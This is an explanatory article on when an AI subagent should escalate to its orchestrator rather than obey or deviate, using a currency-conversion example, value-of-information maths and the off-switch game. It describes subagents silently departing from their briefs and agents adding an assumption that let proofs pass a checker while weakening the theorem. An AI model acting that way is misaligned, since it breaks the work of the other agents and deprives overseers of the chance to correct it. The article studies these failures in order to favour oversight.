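# When an AI subagent should escalate to its orchestrator instead of obeying or deviating

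## The subagent's three options when it learns something unexpected

A large language model working as an agent reads instructions, takes an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and decides what to do next. It can only use information that fits in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Developers therefore often split long jobs among several instances of the model. One instance, the orchestrator, plans the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. The others, the subagents, carry out one part each.

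The orchestrator writes its instructions before the work starts, so it cannot know what the subagents will find. When a subagent finds something that puts the instructions in doubt, it can follow them anyway, depart from them on its own judgement, or go back to the orchestrator. The best choice depends on how much time and effort a question would take, how much harm a mistake would do, and what the subagent and the orchestrator each know at the time. The way delegation works determines much of this in advance.

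### How an orchestrator delegates

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, give a compact formal description, taken from a system for long web research. At each step $t$ the orchestrator produces a thought, takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. Delegating is simply one of the available actions, $a_t = \text{call\_sub\_agent}(b)$, where $b$ is the brief: the written instructions for the subtask. The call starts a separate run,

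$$H^{\text{sub}} = (b, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_S, a_S, o_S), r),$$

which begins from $b$ alone and ends in a report $r$. The orchestrator then receives $o_t = r$ and nothing else. The subagent never sees the orchestrator's history, and the orchestrator never sees the subagent's intermediate steps.

The orchestrator and subagent run on the same model. Lan and colleagues prefer to think of them as a single agent that manages its own context cleverly, which seems fair for most purposes. This view fits less well once the subagent learns something new, because the two instances then have different information.

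The separation is meant to save space in the orchestrator's context, since gathering information uses many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) but needs little judgement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents*, a subagent starts with a fresh context, without the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has read. It works from a delegation message and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction files, and by default it uses the orchestrator's model. If it runs in the background, the orchestrator receives its result as a completion notice in a later turn. One exception to the fresh context is the "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation up to that point.

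Much therefore depends on the brief. The developer Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its research system, in which each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Lan and colleagues also want the brief to explain why the subtask matters, what the orchestrator has already established, what remains uncertain, and which directions it has ruled out. They report that subagents given a bare instruction search aimlessly or re-investigate settled facts.

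Several subagents usually work at once. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a project in which agents turned a theorem from quantum physics into computer-checked proofs. The orchestrator typically launched three to five subagents at a time, gave each its own files to edit, merged the changes as they came back and checked the combined state with a full build. In Claude Code, ordinary subagents report to the main conversation and cannot talk to one another, so Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends parallel subagents for subtasks that do not depend on each other. But the orchestrator decides which subtasks are independent when it divides the job, and a later discovery can show that it was wrong.

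### Three copies and a price format

Suppose a company's billing system stores prices as decimal fractions, which has caused rounding errors. The orchestrator decides to store every price as a whole number of cents, so $19.99 becomes 1999. It gives the work to three copies of its own model. One converts the price list, one the invoices, and one the payments and refunds.

The copy working on the price list discovers that the company has customers in Kuwait. The Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils, so a price can be 4.125 dinars, which is not a whole number of hundredths. This discovery is a surprise, meaning local information that the brief doesn't cover and that bears on whether the brief is right.

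To *obey* is to carry out the brief as written despite the surprise. The copy truncates 4.125 dinars to 412 hundredths, and the company loses five fils on every sale. If the conversion also deletes the old column, the exact price is lost too. Nothing visibly breaks, and every test that uses dollars still passes.

A subagent *deviates* when it departs from the brief on its own judgement without first telling the orchestrator. The copy switches the price list to thousandths, which now stores 4.125 dinars exactly, as 4125, and $19.99 as 19990. The invoice code still assumes hundredths, so it reads those numbers as 41.25 dinars and $199.90 and bills customers ten times the price. If the copy changed only the dinar prices, only Kuwaiti customers would be overcharged. This is a coordination failure, because each part of the system looks sensible alone and the loss comes from combining them. If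 all three copies had switched to thousandths, the result would have been better than the original plan.

To *escalate* is to report the surprise to the orchestrator, ask it a question, or hand the decision back to it. The copy explains the problem with dinars and asks what to do. This uses tokens, the orchestrator's attention, and perhaps some waiting time. The orchestrator might tell all three copies to use thousandths, in which case asking has saved the project. Or it might reply that the company is leaving Kuwait next month and truncation is fine, in which case asking has made very little difference. Weighing those outcomes requires payoff numbers, and the theory of the value of information provides a way to use them.

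A subagent can settle many of the questions its brief leaves open without deviating. In the physics project, the agents proved a special case of the theorem by a nonstandard route because the existing proof library already contained the tools for it. This was not a deviation, since nobody had prescribed a route. Lu and colleagues left tactical decisions to the agents (which existing results to use, when to abandon a failed approach) and strategic ones to the human supervisor (whether the formal statement was the intended theorem, with the right assumptions). In the billing job, the order in which to convert the tables is a tactical decision, but the unit of storage isn't, because the siblings' code depends on it.

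The same project shows how much rework a silent departure can cause. Early on, the agents introduced an extra assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. The proof checker accepted the result because the proof was correct for the statement as written. By the time the human supervisor pointed out the problem, many later results depended on the assumption, and removing it meant reorganizing many earlier arguments. This is only one project, described by the people who ran it, but the problem seems general. An automatic check compares the work with a written specification, so it can't detect that the specification itself is wrong.

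A subagent can also obey or deviate and then mention the surprise in its final report. This is much better than not reporting it, because the orchestrator can then repair the damage. But the orchestrator learns of the surprise only after the subagent has acted, and by then other subagents may have finished work that has to change.

### What each side knows

The price-list subagent can count how many dinar prices use the third decimal and estimate how much money truncation would lose. But it has no information about whether the invoice code could handle thousandths, how far the invoice work has got, or whether the user mentioned foreign customers at the start of the conversation.

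The orchestrator, by contrast, wrote all three briefs and has the user's request, but it has no information about the dinar issue. In Lan and colleagues' system, only the orchestrator has a complete view across subtasks, so subagents gather evidence and test specific hypotheses while the orchestrator makes every decision about direction. They adopted this as a design principle and did not test it separately, but the reasoning carries over to the billing job, where neither the subagent nor the orchestrator can judge the change of format alone.

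The subagent often cannot see what its siblings are doing. Claude Code, for example, can give a subagent its own copy of the repository, which does not contain the siblings' unfinished edits. Even in a shared directory, half-written invoice code is weak evidence of what the finished version will rely on.

Another approach is to send more context at the start. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that builds each subagent's prompt from the overall goal, the results of any tasks it depends on, and the status of the other tasks in the group, so that the subagent should never need to query the orchestrator partway through. This would help in the billing case, because a copy that can see two siblings working on the same conversion has good reason to think that changing the unit alone is dangerous. It still would not know what to do about the dinar, which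 nobody knew about when the framework assembled the prompt. A fork has the same limit, because it inherits only what the orchestrator knew at the moment of the split.

Sharing a model helps only a little. A copy may predict quite well how the orchestrator would reason from a given set of facts, but it cannot supply the facts that only the orchestrator has. (Similar copies also tend to decide alike, so a bad habit in one is probably a bad habit in all of them.)

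The subagent may also obey without ever treating the situation as a choice. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a person carries out without critical thought. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the boundary of this zone for current AI systems, and that the model complies with anything that does not trigger a hard violation. A tendency to please and a bias towards following instructions may also make an agent reluctant to challenge whoever delegated the task. "Store prices as whole cents" is a harmless instruction, so it would fall well inside the zone. They propose building agents that recognize when a harmless request is ambiguous enough in context that they should challenge the delegator or ask a human to verify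 it. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, so it does not show how often agents obey without thinking.

### Four forms of escalation

Escalations differ in what happens to the work while the subagent waits, and in who holds the task afterwards.

The subagent can **ask a question and halt** until it has an answer. In SemaClaw, when an agent has a question for its user, it emits a structured question, execution pauses, and the answer comes back as if it were the result of a tool call. The framework keeps the session alive during the wait. Halting is the safest way to ask when the next step would be hard to undo, such as deleting the old price column, but it is also where a slow reply does the most harm.

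The subagent can **send a report and keep working**. The price-list copy could tell the orchestrator about the dinar and continue with work that won't need redoing whatever the answer, such as finding every place where the code reads a price. This avoids idle time if such work exists. If the copy keeps converting prices to cents while it waits, it is obeying provisionally and may have to redo that work. Reports also take up their readers' attention. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says one fault of its early research agents was "distracting each other with excessive updates".

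**The subagent can return early with the task unfinished.** It hands over what it has done and explains why it stopped. In the physics project, each agent ran until it reported completion, failure or a partial result, so returning early needed no extra channel. Where the final report is the subagent's only way to reach the orchestrator, an early return can replace a question. Less work is repeated if the orchestrator can later resume the same subagent, as Claude Code allows for most types, because a resumed subagent keeps its full history. A new subagent would have to rediscover the dinar or read about it in its brief.

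An early return does not necessarily stop other subagents, though. SemaClaw's scheduler counts a task as over whether it succeeded, failed or timed out, and then starts the tasks that were waiting for it. Zhu and colleagues chose this so that one failure would not block the whole job. If the price-list copy returned early with a warning, a task that depended on the price list could begin before the orchestrator had decided how to respond.

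In **a full transfer of control**, the subagent passes the task to another agent or back to the orchestrator and has no further part in it. Zhu and colleagues discuss the "handoff" in OpenAI's Swarm, an educational framework in which one agent gives control to another. After a handoff, the first agent can't observe what happens next, and what it learned isn't automatically passed on. A transfer makes sense when the subagent is the wrong one for the job, for example because it lacks access to the payment records. It looks wasteful for the dinar problem, because the instance working on the price list needs one decision and is then best placed to finish the work.

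### Asking the orchestrator and asking a human

The orchestrator is a model, so if it is free, it can answer in the time it takes to read a message and write a reply. It can also change the other subagents' instructions, which a switch to thousandths requires. But it may not know the answer. If the user never said whether the company intends to keep its Kuwaiti customers, the orchestrator can only guess. A confident guess may be worse than having no orchestrator, because the subagent will treat it as a decision.

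A human may know the answer or have the authority to decide, but asking one can be slow. Tomašev and colleagues point out that humans and AI agents work at different speeds and costs, so every step assigned to a person adds delay. They also describe human expertise as a bottleneck, because checking long chains of reasoning and switching between contexts takes mental effort. The human may also be asleep. In the physics project, the supervisor reviewed the human-readable version of the proof in six rounds, each of which turned up 10 to 30 issues. An agent whose doubt arose between two rounds could have waited a long time if it had depended on the next one.

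Claude Code does not give subagents its tool for asking the user questions, so a subagent with a question about the business has to ask the orchestrator, which answers if it can and otherwise asks the user. But when a background subagent attempts an action that needs approval, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name on it. A message from another agent does not count as approval, so although the orchestrator can decide the format of the prices, it cannot authorize a blocked command on the user's behalf.

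### Escalation as part of the plan

Escalation can be part of the plan, rather than a failure of it or a mild form of disobedience. An ex ante plan is a rule of action chosen before any copy has seen its local information, and it can contain conditions. The orchestrator could have written, "Store prices as whole cents, but if you find a price that this format cannot represent exactly, stop and report it before converting anything." That brief requires a copy to report the dinar price instead of truncating it.

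The orchestrator can write this rule without foreseeing the dinar, as long as it foresees that the format might not fit everything and says what a copy should do in that case. It could also remove the need to ask by instructing every copy to store each currency in its smallest unit. A copy that used fils would then be following its instructions, and the other copies would know what to expect.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend something similar for contracts between agents. Before work begins, the parties should agree on how often to report progress and on the exact level of autonomy, and the contract should allow renegotiation after unforeseen external events. Their concern is partly fairness between separate parties, which hardly arises among copies of one model working for one user. But an agreed procedure is still useful there, because a subagent doesn't have to work out mid-task whether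 it is allowed to speak up.

Such rules also have drawbacks. Each condition makes the brief longer, and a vague one ("ask if anything seems odd") can lead the subagent to ask many needless questions. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty, an elaborate delegation procedure can take more effort than the task justifies. An escalation rule therefore needs a threshold of doubt or stakes above which the subagent should ask, and that threshold should depend on how much the answer is likely to improve the decision.

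## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

An answer helps only if it leads to a better decision. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), developed a way to calculate it for economic decisions that depend on sampling, and Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" followed in 1966. A subagent can use the same calculation to decide when to escalate.

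### The value of an answer

Suppose an agent doesn't know which of several situations $\theta$ it is in. Its belief $b$ gives each situation a probability, and $U(\theta,a)$ measures how well action $a$ turns out in situation $\theta$. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the theory to language-model agents and write the value of acting immediately as

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

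An agent that first asks a question $q$ hears answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid q)$, updates its belief to $b_y$, and then takes the action that now looks best. The value of information is the average result of doing this, minus the result of acting immediately:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

If asking costs $c$, the agent should ask when $\text{VoI}(q) > c$.

For an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and act as it had planned. The value is zero when the same action is best after every possible answer.

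### The billing example in numbers

In the billing job, the price-list subagent has found dinar prices that don't fit the format in its brief. Suppose the brief is wrong if the company is keeping its Kuwaiti customers, and right if it is about to leave Kuwait. Let $p$ be the probability that the brief is wrong. The losses below are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

If the subagent obeys, it loses nothing when the brief is right and 100 when the brief is wrong. Its expected loss is $100p$.

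If it deviates, it switches the price list to thousandths. When the brief was right, the switch was needless and costs 60. Whether or not the brief was right, the new format clashes with the siblings' work, which costs another 4. The expected loss is

$$60(1-p) + 4 = 64 - 60p.$$

We assume for now that the orchestrator always answers correctly and passes any change on to the siblings. If the subagent asks, its only loss is then the 8 for the question itself, whatever $p$ is.

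Take away the option of asking, and the subagent should obey when $p$ is low and deviate when it is high. The switch comes where the two losses are equal:

$$100p = 64 - 60p \quad\Rightarrow\quad 160p = 64 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.4.$$

At that point the expected loss is 40 either way, which is the worst position the subagent can be in.

If the subagent can ask, escalating is better than obeying when $8 < 100p$, or $p > 0.08$. It is better than deviating when $8 < 64 - 60p$, or $p < 56/60$, which is about 0.93. The subagent should therefore escalate when $p$ is between 0.08 and 0.93, which includes the case where it is 90 percent sure its brief is fine.

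Asking reduces the expected loss most at $p = 0.4$, where it replaces an expected loss of 40 with a cost of 8. Raising the cost of asking narrows the band from both ends until it vanishes at a cost of 40. Above that, the subagent does better to choose between obeying and deviating without asking, however unsure it is.

The general version is easier to use for other tasks. Let $a$ be the loss from obeying a wrong brief, $b$ the loss from needlessly departing from a right one, $k$ the cost of clashing with siblings and $c$ the cost of asking. Escalation is best when

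$$\frac{c}{a} < p < 1 - \frac{c-k}{b}.$$

The lower limit depends only on the ratio of a question's cost to the damage from obeying a bad brief. If every loss in the example were ten times as large and a question still cost 8, the subagent should ask once $p$ passed 0.008. If every loss were a tenth as large, the worst expected loss without asking would be 4, so the subagent should never ask a question that costs 8. A threshold that suits a database migration would therefore be far too cautious for the wording of a code comment.

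The upper limit depends on $k$. If a clash costs more than a question, the limit rises above 1 and silent deviation is never the best choice, however certain the subagent is that the brief is wrong. The figure of 4 assumes that a test of the combined code catches the mismatch before any bills go out. If customers might receive bills for ten times the price, 4 is far too low, and the subagent should never switch the format without telling anyone.

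Part of the benefit of escalation here is coordination. When $p = 1$, the subagent has nothing left to learn, but messaging the orchestrator still saves 4 because the orchestrator can change the siblings' instructions. A textbook calculation for a single decision-maker would leave this out. Coordination is a small part of the total in this example: at $p = 0.4$, escalation saves 40, of which 38.4 comes from knowing the answer and 1.6 from avoiding the clash.

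The cost of 8 is the number most likely to vary in practice. It is based on an orchestrator that is free to answer, and it would rise if many subagents asked at once.

### An orchestrator that sometimes answers wrongly

Now suppose the orchestrator gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and the subagent and its siblings follow whatever it decides. If the brief is wrong, one time in ten the orchestrator tells the subagent to carry on, and the company loses 100. If the brief is right, one time in ten it orders a needless change that costs 60. The siblings change too, so there is no clash. The expected loss from asking becomes

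$$8 + 0.1 \times 100p + 0.1 \times 60(1-p) = 14 + 4p.$$

Asking is now better than obeying when $14 + 4p < 100p$, or $p > 14/96 \approx 0.15$. It is better than deviating when $14 + 4p < 64 - 60p$, or $p < 50/64 \approx 0.78$. The range of $p$ where asking is best has narrowed at both ends, but it still covers most cases of real doubt.

| Chance the brief is wrong | Obey | Deviate | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer right 90% of the time |
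|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 61 | 8 | 14.2 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 58 | 8 | 14.4 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 15.6 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 13 | 8 | 17.4 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 7 | 8 | 17.8 |

At 0.10 and 0.85, whether the subagent should ask depends on the orchestrator's reliability. If the orchestrator is sure to answer correctly, the subagent should ask. Otherwise, it should obey at 0.10 and deviate at 0.85.

With an orchestrator this fallible, some questions would be worthless even if asking had no downside. When $p = 0.05$, an order from the orchestrator to change course raises the probability that the brief is wrong to $0.045/(0.045 + 0.095)$, or about 0.32, by Bayes' rule. A coordinated change makes sense only when that probability is above 0.375, where $60(1-p)$ falls below $100p$. The subagent would be right to obey the original brief whatever the orchestrator answered, so it has no reason to ask.

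The band disappears when the orchestrator is wrong about 42 percent of the time, because asking at $p = 0.4$ then costs as much as not asking. If the orchestrator knows no more about the company's plans than the subagent does and makes the best guess for the whole team, its answer adds no information about those plans. The answer can then save at most the 4 that a clash would cost, which is less than the cost of the question.

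### When more information doesn't help

A subagent can be very unsure about something that doesn't affect what it should do. For example, it may not know whether the company has 50 Kuwaiti customers or 500. If either number justifies storing dinar prices exactly, asking which is right has no value.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a set of planning tasks around this distinction. An agent receives an incomplete description of a problem, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, and can question an operator who holds the missing facts. An optimization program scores how much each missing fact matters. It takes the problem with and without the fact, finds the single plan whose worse result across the two versions is best, and records how far that result falls short of the optimum. A score of zero means that one plan is optimal in both versions.

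In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. The best achievable profit is \$2,800. It would be \$3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had not changed, and \$5,110 if the price of maltose had not changed. Both changes reduce profit, but the glucose price scores zero because it leaves the best blend unchanged. The maltose price changes the best blend, so an agent should ask about it.

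The value of a fact can also depend on which other facts the agent has. In a task with two vehicles carrying passengers, one vehicle has to return earlier than the records say. This fact scores 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on ride times scores 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. This makes it hard for a subagent to judge what to raise, because other subagents may have the facts that make its own surprise important. The dinar prices might look too minor to raise until the subagent working on payments finds that the payment provider rejects truncated amounts.

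Some methods aim to reduce uncertainty, which is a related but different target. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it narrows down the user's true goal, and has the agent ask only when the answer should also improve its later use of tools. Without that second condition, an agent could ask questions whose answers wouldn't help it act, such as questions about glucose prices.

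Current models seem to find this distinction hard. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't, and tested four models. Before submitting their first plan, the models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

The choice between doing nothing, asking and acting long predates language-model agents. Horvitz analyzed it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, a text classifier estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

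Horvitz begins with just two options, acting ($A$) and not acting ($\neg A$), and two possibilities, that the user has the goal ($G$) or doesn't ($\neg G$). The expected utility of acting is

$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G),$$

and the formula for not acting has the same form. Plotted against $p$, the two are straight lines. Setting them equal gives the threshold above which LookOut should act:

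$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

The numerator is the harm from acting when the user doesn't want the action, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit from acting when the user does want it. If deviating counts as acting and obeying as doing nothing, the harm in the billing example is 64 and the benefit is 96, so $p^* = 64/160 = 0.4$, as before.

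Asking adds a third line. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action and worse than taking a wanted one, because a user who wants an appointment would rather have it without a conversation. The asking line therefore tends to be flatter. Where it rises above the other two, it creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. In the billing example, these two thresholds are 0.08 and 0.93.

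Horvitz also says the thresholds should change with circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut should then require a higher probability before acting. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. An orchestrator could set a threshold in a brief, for example by telling subagents to report any format problem they think has more than a one in ten chance of losing data. Horvitz points out that thresholds set by hand still imply some underlying utilities. A developer who gives every subagent the same threshold for every task is in effect assuming that a mistake is always equally harmful relative to a question.

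The comparison is imperfect because LookOut's default, doing nothing, was fairly safe. The user could still open the calendar by hand. A subagent's default is to obey, and obeying an instruction to rewrite a database can do real damage.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches a stronger conclusion about deferring to someone else, under stronger assumptions. A robot has a planned action that would give a human some utility $U$, which may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but has only a probability distribution over $U$. The human decides based on the true $U$.

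A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ isn't negative. Waiting therefore gives an expected utility of $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, while the better of acting and switching off gives $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action's value $U$ is 10 with probability 0.7 and $-20$ with probability 0.3. Acting gives $7 - 6 = 1$ on average, and switching off gives 0. Waiting gives 7 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this result is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero.

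The result holds only if the overseer is rational and asking loses no value. If the probability of the good outcome rises to 0.99, acting now gives 9.7 and waiting gives 9.9, only 0.2 more. If the delay reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, waiting gives 9.4 and the robot should act. If the delay loses nothing but the human makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, waiting gives $0.9 \times 9.9 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 8.89$, which is also worse than acting. In the first version of the example, where there is much more doubt, waiting with the same error rate gives 5.7, still far better than the 1 from acting.

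Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with error-prone overseers themselves. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible because the toddler has little idea when to press it. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

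Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of utility $U$, so its derivative $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to changes in utility. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human's choices reflect the action's actual utility, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human often overrules it anyway.

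The original paper's formula assumes, for convenience, that beliefs are normally distributed and that human error follows a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticizes both assumptions as typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that five summary statistics determine that choice.

For a subagent, the assumption that the overseer knows $U$ causes more trouble than the shape of the distribution. The orchestrator has never heard of the dinar prices. If the subagent asks only "May I store prices in thousandths?", the orchestrator will judge the request by what it already knows and quite reasonably refuse. It can act like the rational human in the game only if the message contains the surprise and what would follow from each choice. So the subagent partly determines how reliable its overseer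 is. (*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) takes up the case where the players can't observe everything.)

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer to the human but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. An agent that can look things up may do better to gather more evidence before it asks.

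### When the overseer gives bad orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the opposite problem, an overseer who sometimes gives poor orders. In its model, a human who knows the goal gives an order at each step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The human tends to give good orders but sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the stakes are small. The robot estimates what the human wants from all the orders so far, then takes the best action according to that estimate.

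They prove that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It ends up always obeying only if the human's orders are always optimal. Many imperfect orders can together reveal the goal better than the latest order does, and a robot that must carry out every order gives up this advantage. Taken alone, this result supports letting subagents deviate.

But the proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the human might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some relevant considerations from that model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. They advise eventually building robots that judge orders intelligently and, until then,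 ensuring that robots err towards obedience.

They also suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period while testing whether its model could make sense of such orders at all. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. Subagents could do something similar, since a brief that looks pointless under every purpose a subagent can think of may well reflect something it hasn't seen.

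In the billing job, the subagent could be missing the real chance that the company is leaving Kuwait, which the user mentioned only to the orchestrator. Suppose the subagent puts $p$ at 0.95 when someone who knew about those plans would say 0.7. It deviates and expects to lose 7, but its true expected loss is 22. The loss from asking would have been 8 in either case. A big advantage of escalation is that, with a reliable orchestrator, this loss doesn't depend on $p$, so misjudging $p$ doesn't increase it. The worst loss is 100 from obeying and 64 from deviating, while the expected loss from asking never exceeds 18, even with an orchestrator that is wrong a tenth of the time.

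Milli and colleagues' results are good evidence against confident deviation by an agent with incomplete information. They are weaker evidence for obeying when a quick question would supply the missing information, because the robot in their model cannot ask questions.

### Language models that do the calculation

Dong and colleagues turned the value-of-information rule into a procedure that a language model can follow. The model assigns a probability to each possibility, such as each disease a patient might have, and generates a few candidate questions. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer. It uses these results to estimate the question's value. The model asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise commits to an action.

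They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and online shopping. The main comparison was with a confidence threshold, where an agent keeps asking until it is, say, 90 percent sure. In one example, a correct animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, the agent using the value of information stopped after eight questions at 55 percent confidence and guessed correctly, while the threshold agent continued to question 17. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped at question nine with 90 percent confidence and a wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent estimated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, continued to question 13 and diagnosed the illness correctly. These are two selected conversations, but they illustrate why a single confidence level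 can't suit both tasks.

Across varying costs, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the combined animal and medical task, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Asking roughly as many questions as the rules allowed scored slightly higher, at 14.40, which makes sense when the cost is so low. Careful calculation matters more when the cost is higher. At 0.05 per question, Gemini scored 5.01 with the method and 3.65 with the best alternative.

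At a cost of 0.20, though, the method scored $-0.96$, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that asks only when it expects to gain should do at least as well as one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities fairly well calibrated for animals and less so for diagnoses. The rule depends on accurate estimates, and a subagent deciding whether to ask about a surprise has to estimate $p$, the losses and the orchestrator's reliability while seeing only its part of the job.

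*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces work on this trade-off from Rao and Daumé (2018), who ranked clarification questions by the expected value of perfect information, to newer systems that learn when an interruption is worthwhile. The paper adds that an answer loses value as the agent commits more work to a wrong assumption.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) builds the trade-off into a score for assistants that must work out what a user wants. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting step by step without seeing the full situation.) After a conversation, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks. It earns up to 1.5 points depending on how high it ranks the true one, and loses 0.02 for every turn it used. A question that moves the true task up one place gains about 0.107,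 which is more than the penalty for five turns. Yet GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking after one or two turns, and when users began with only a vague request, it ranked the right task first in fewer than a quarter of cases.

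## Theory: delay, waiting and the moment to escalate

A subagent that doubts its work can escalate now, or carry on and escalate later. Carrying on uses time and tokens, but it may show whether the doubt was justified. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent at each step either stops and accepts the consequences or uses more time and tokens to make another observation. After escalating, the subagent faces a similar problem in deciding how long to wait for a reply.

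### A running estimate of success

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping to a pair of language models. A small "junior" model starts each task and can hand it to a stronger "senior" model at any point. The handover is final, so the senior finishes the task. A subagent's decision to escalate has the same structure, although an orchestrator is often no stronger than its subagents, and its advantage then has to come from what it knows.

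Let $B_t$ be the probability, after $t$ steps, that the junior's finished answer will be correct. Each step produces a signal $e_t$, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The estimate of success then changes by Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \log\frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}} + \log\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}.$$

Here $f_1(e_t)$ is how likely the signal is in a run that will succeed, and $f_0(e_t)$ is how likely it is in a run that will fail. Developers have to estimate both likelihoods from past runs with known outcomes. Shaikh stresses this because a model can be confident but wrong, so its raw uncertainty is only evidence about whether it will fail.

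Each further step by the junior costs $\kappa$, and a complete answer takes $T$ steps. Handing over costs $\gamma$, which covers the senior's computation and the added delay. A wrong final answer costs $L$, and the senior is right with probability $q$. Escalating now therefore has an expected cost of $\gamma + (1-q)L$, while finishing alone costs $(T-t)\kappa + (1-B_t)L$. Escalating is cheaper when $B_t$ is below

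$$\tau_t = q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

The threshold rises with the senior's reliability and falls as the penalty for handing over grows relative to the penalty for a mistake. The last term is the penalty for the remaining steps, which the junior avoids by stopping, so it is zero at the final step. With $q=0.9$, $\gamma=0.15$ and $L=1$, the final threshold is 0.75, so a junior that has finished its work should keep the task only if it is at least 75 percent sure of the answer.

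Shaikh calls this threshold myopic, because it compares escalating now with never escalating. The junior can also take one more step and then decide. If $V_t(b)$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the estimate is $b$, then

$$V_t(b) = \min\{\gamma + (1-q)L,\;\; \kappa + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \mid B_t=b]\}.$$

A program can solve this by working backwards from the last step. The expected change in the estimate from one more signal is zero, because the possible good and bad news balance out. The signal is still useful because the junior can carry on after good news and escalate after bad news.

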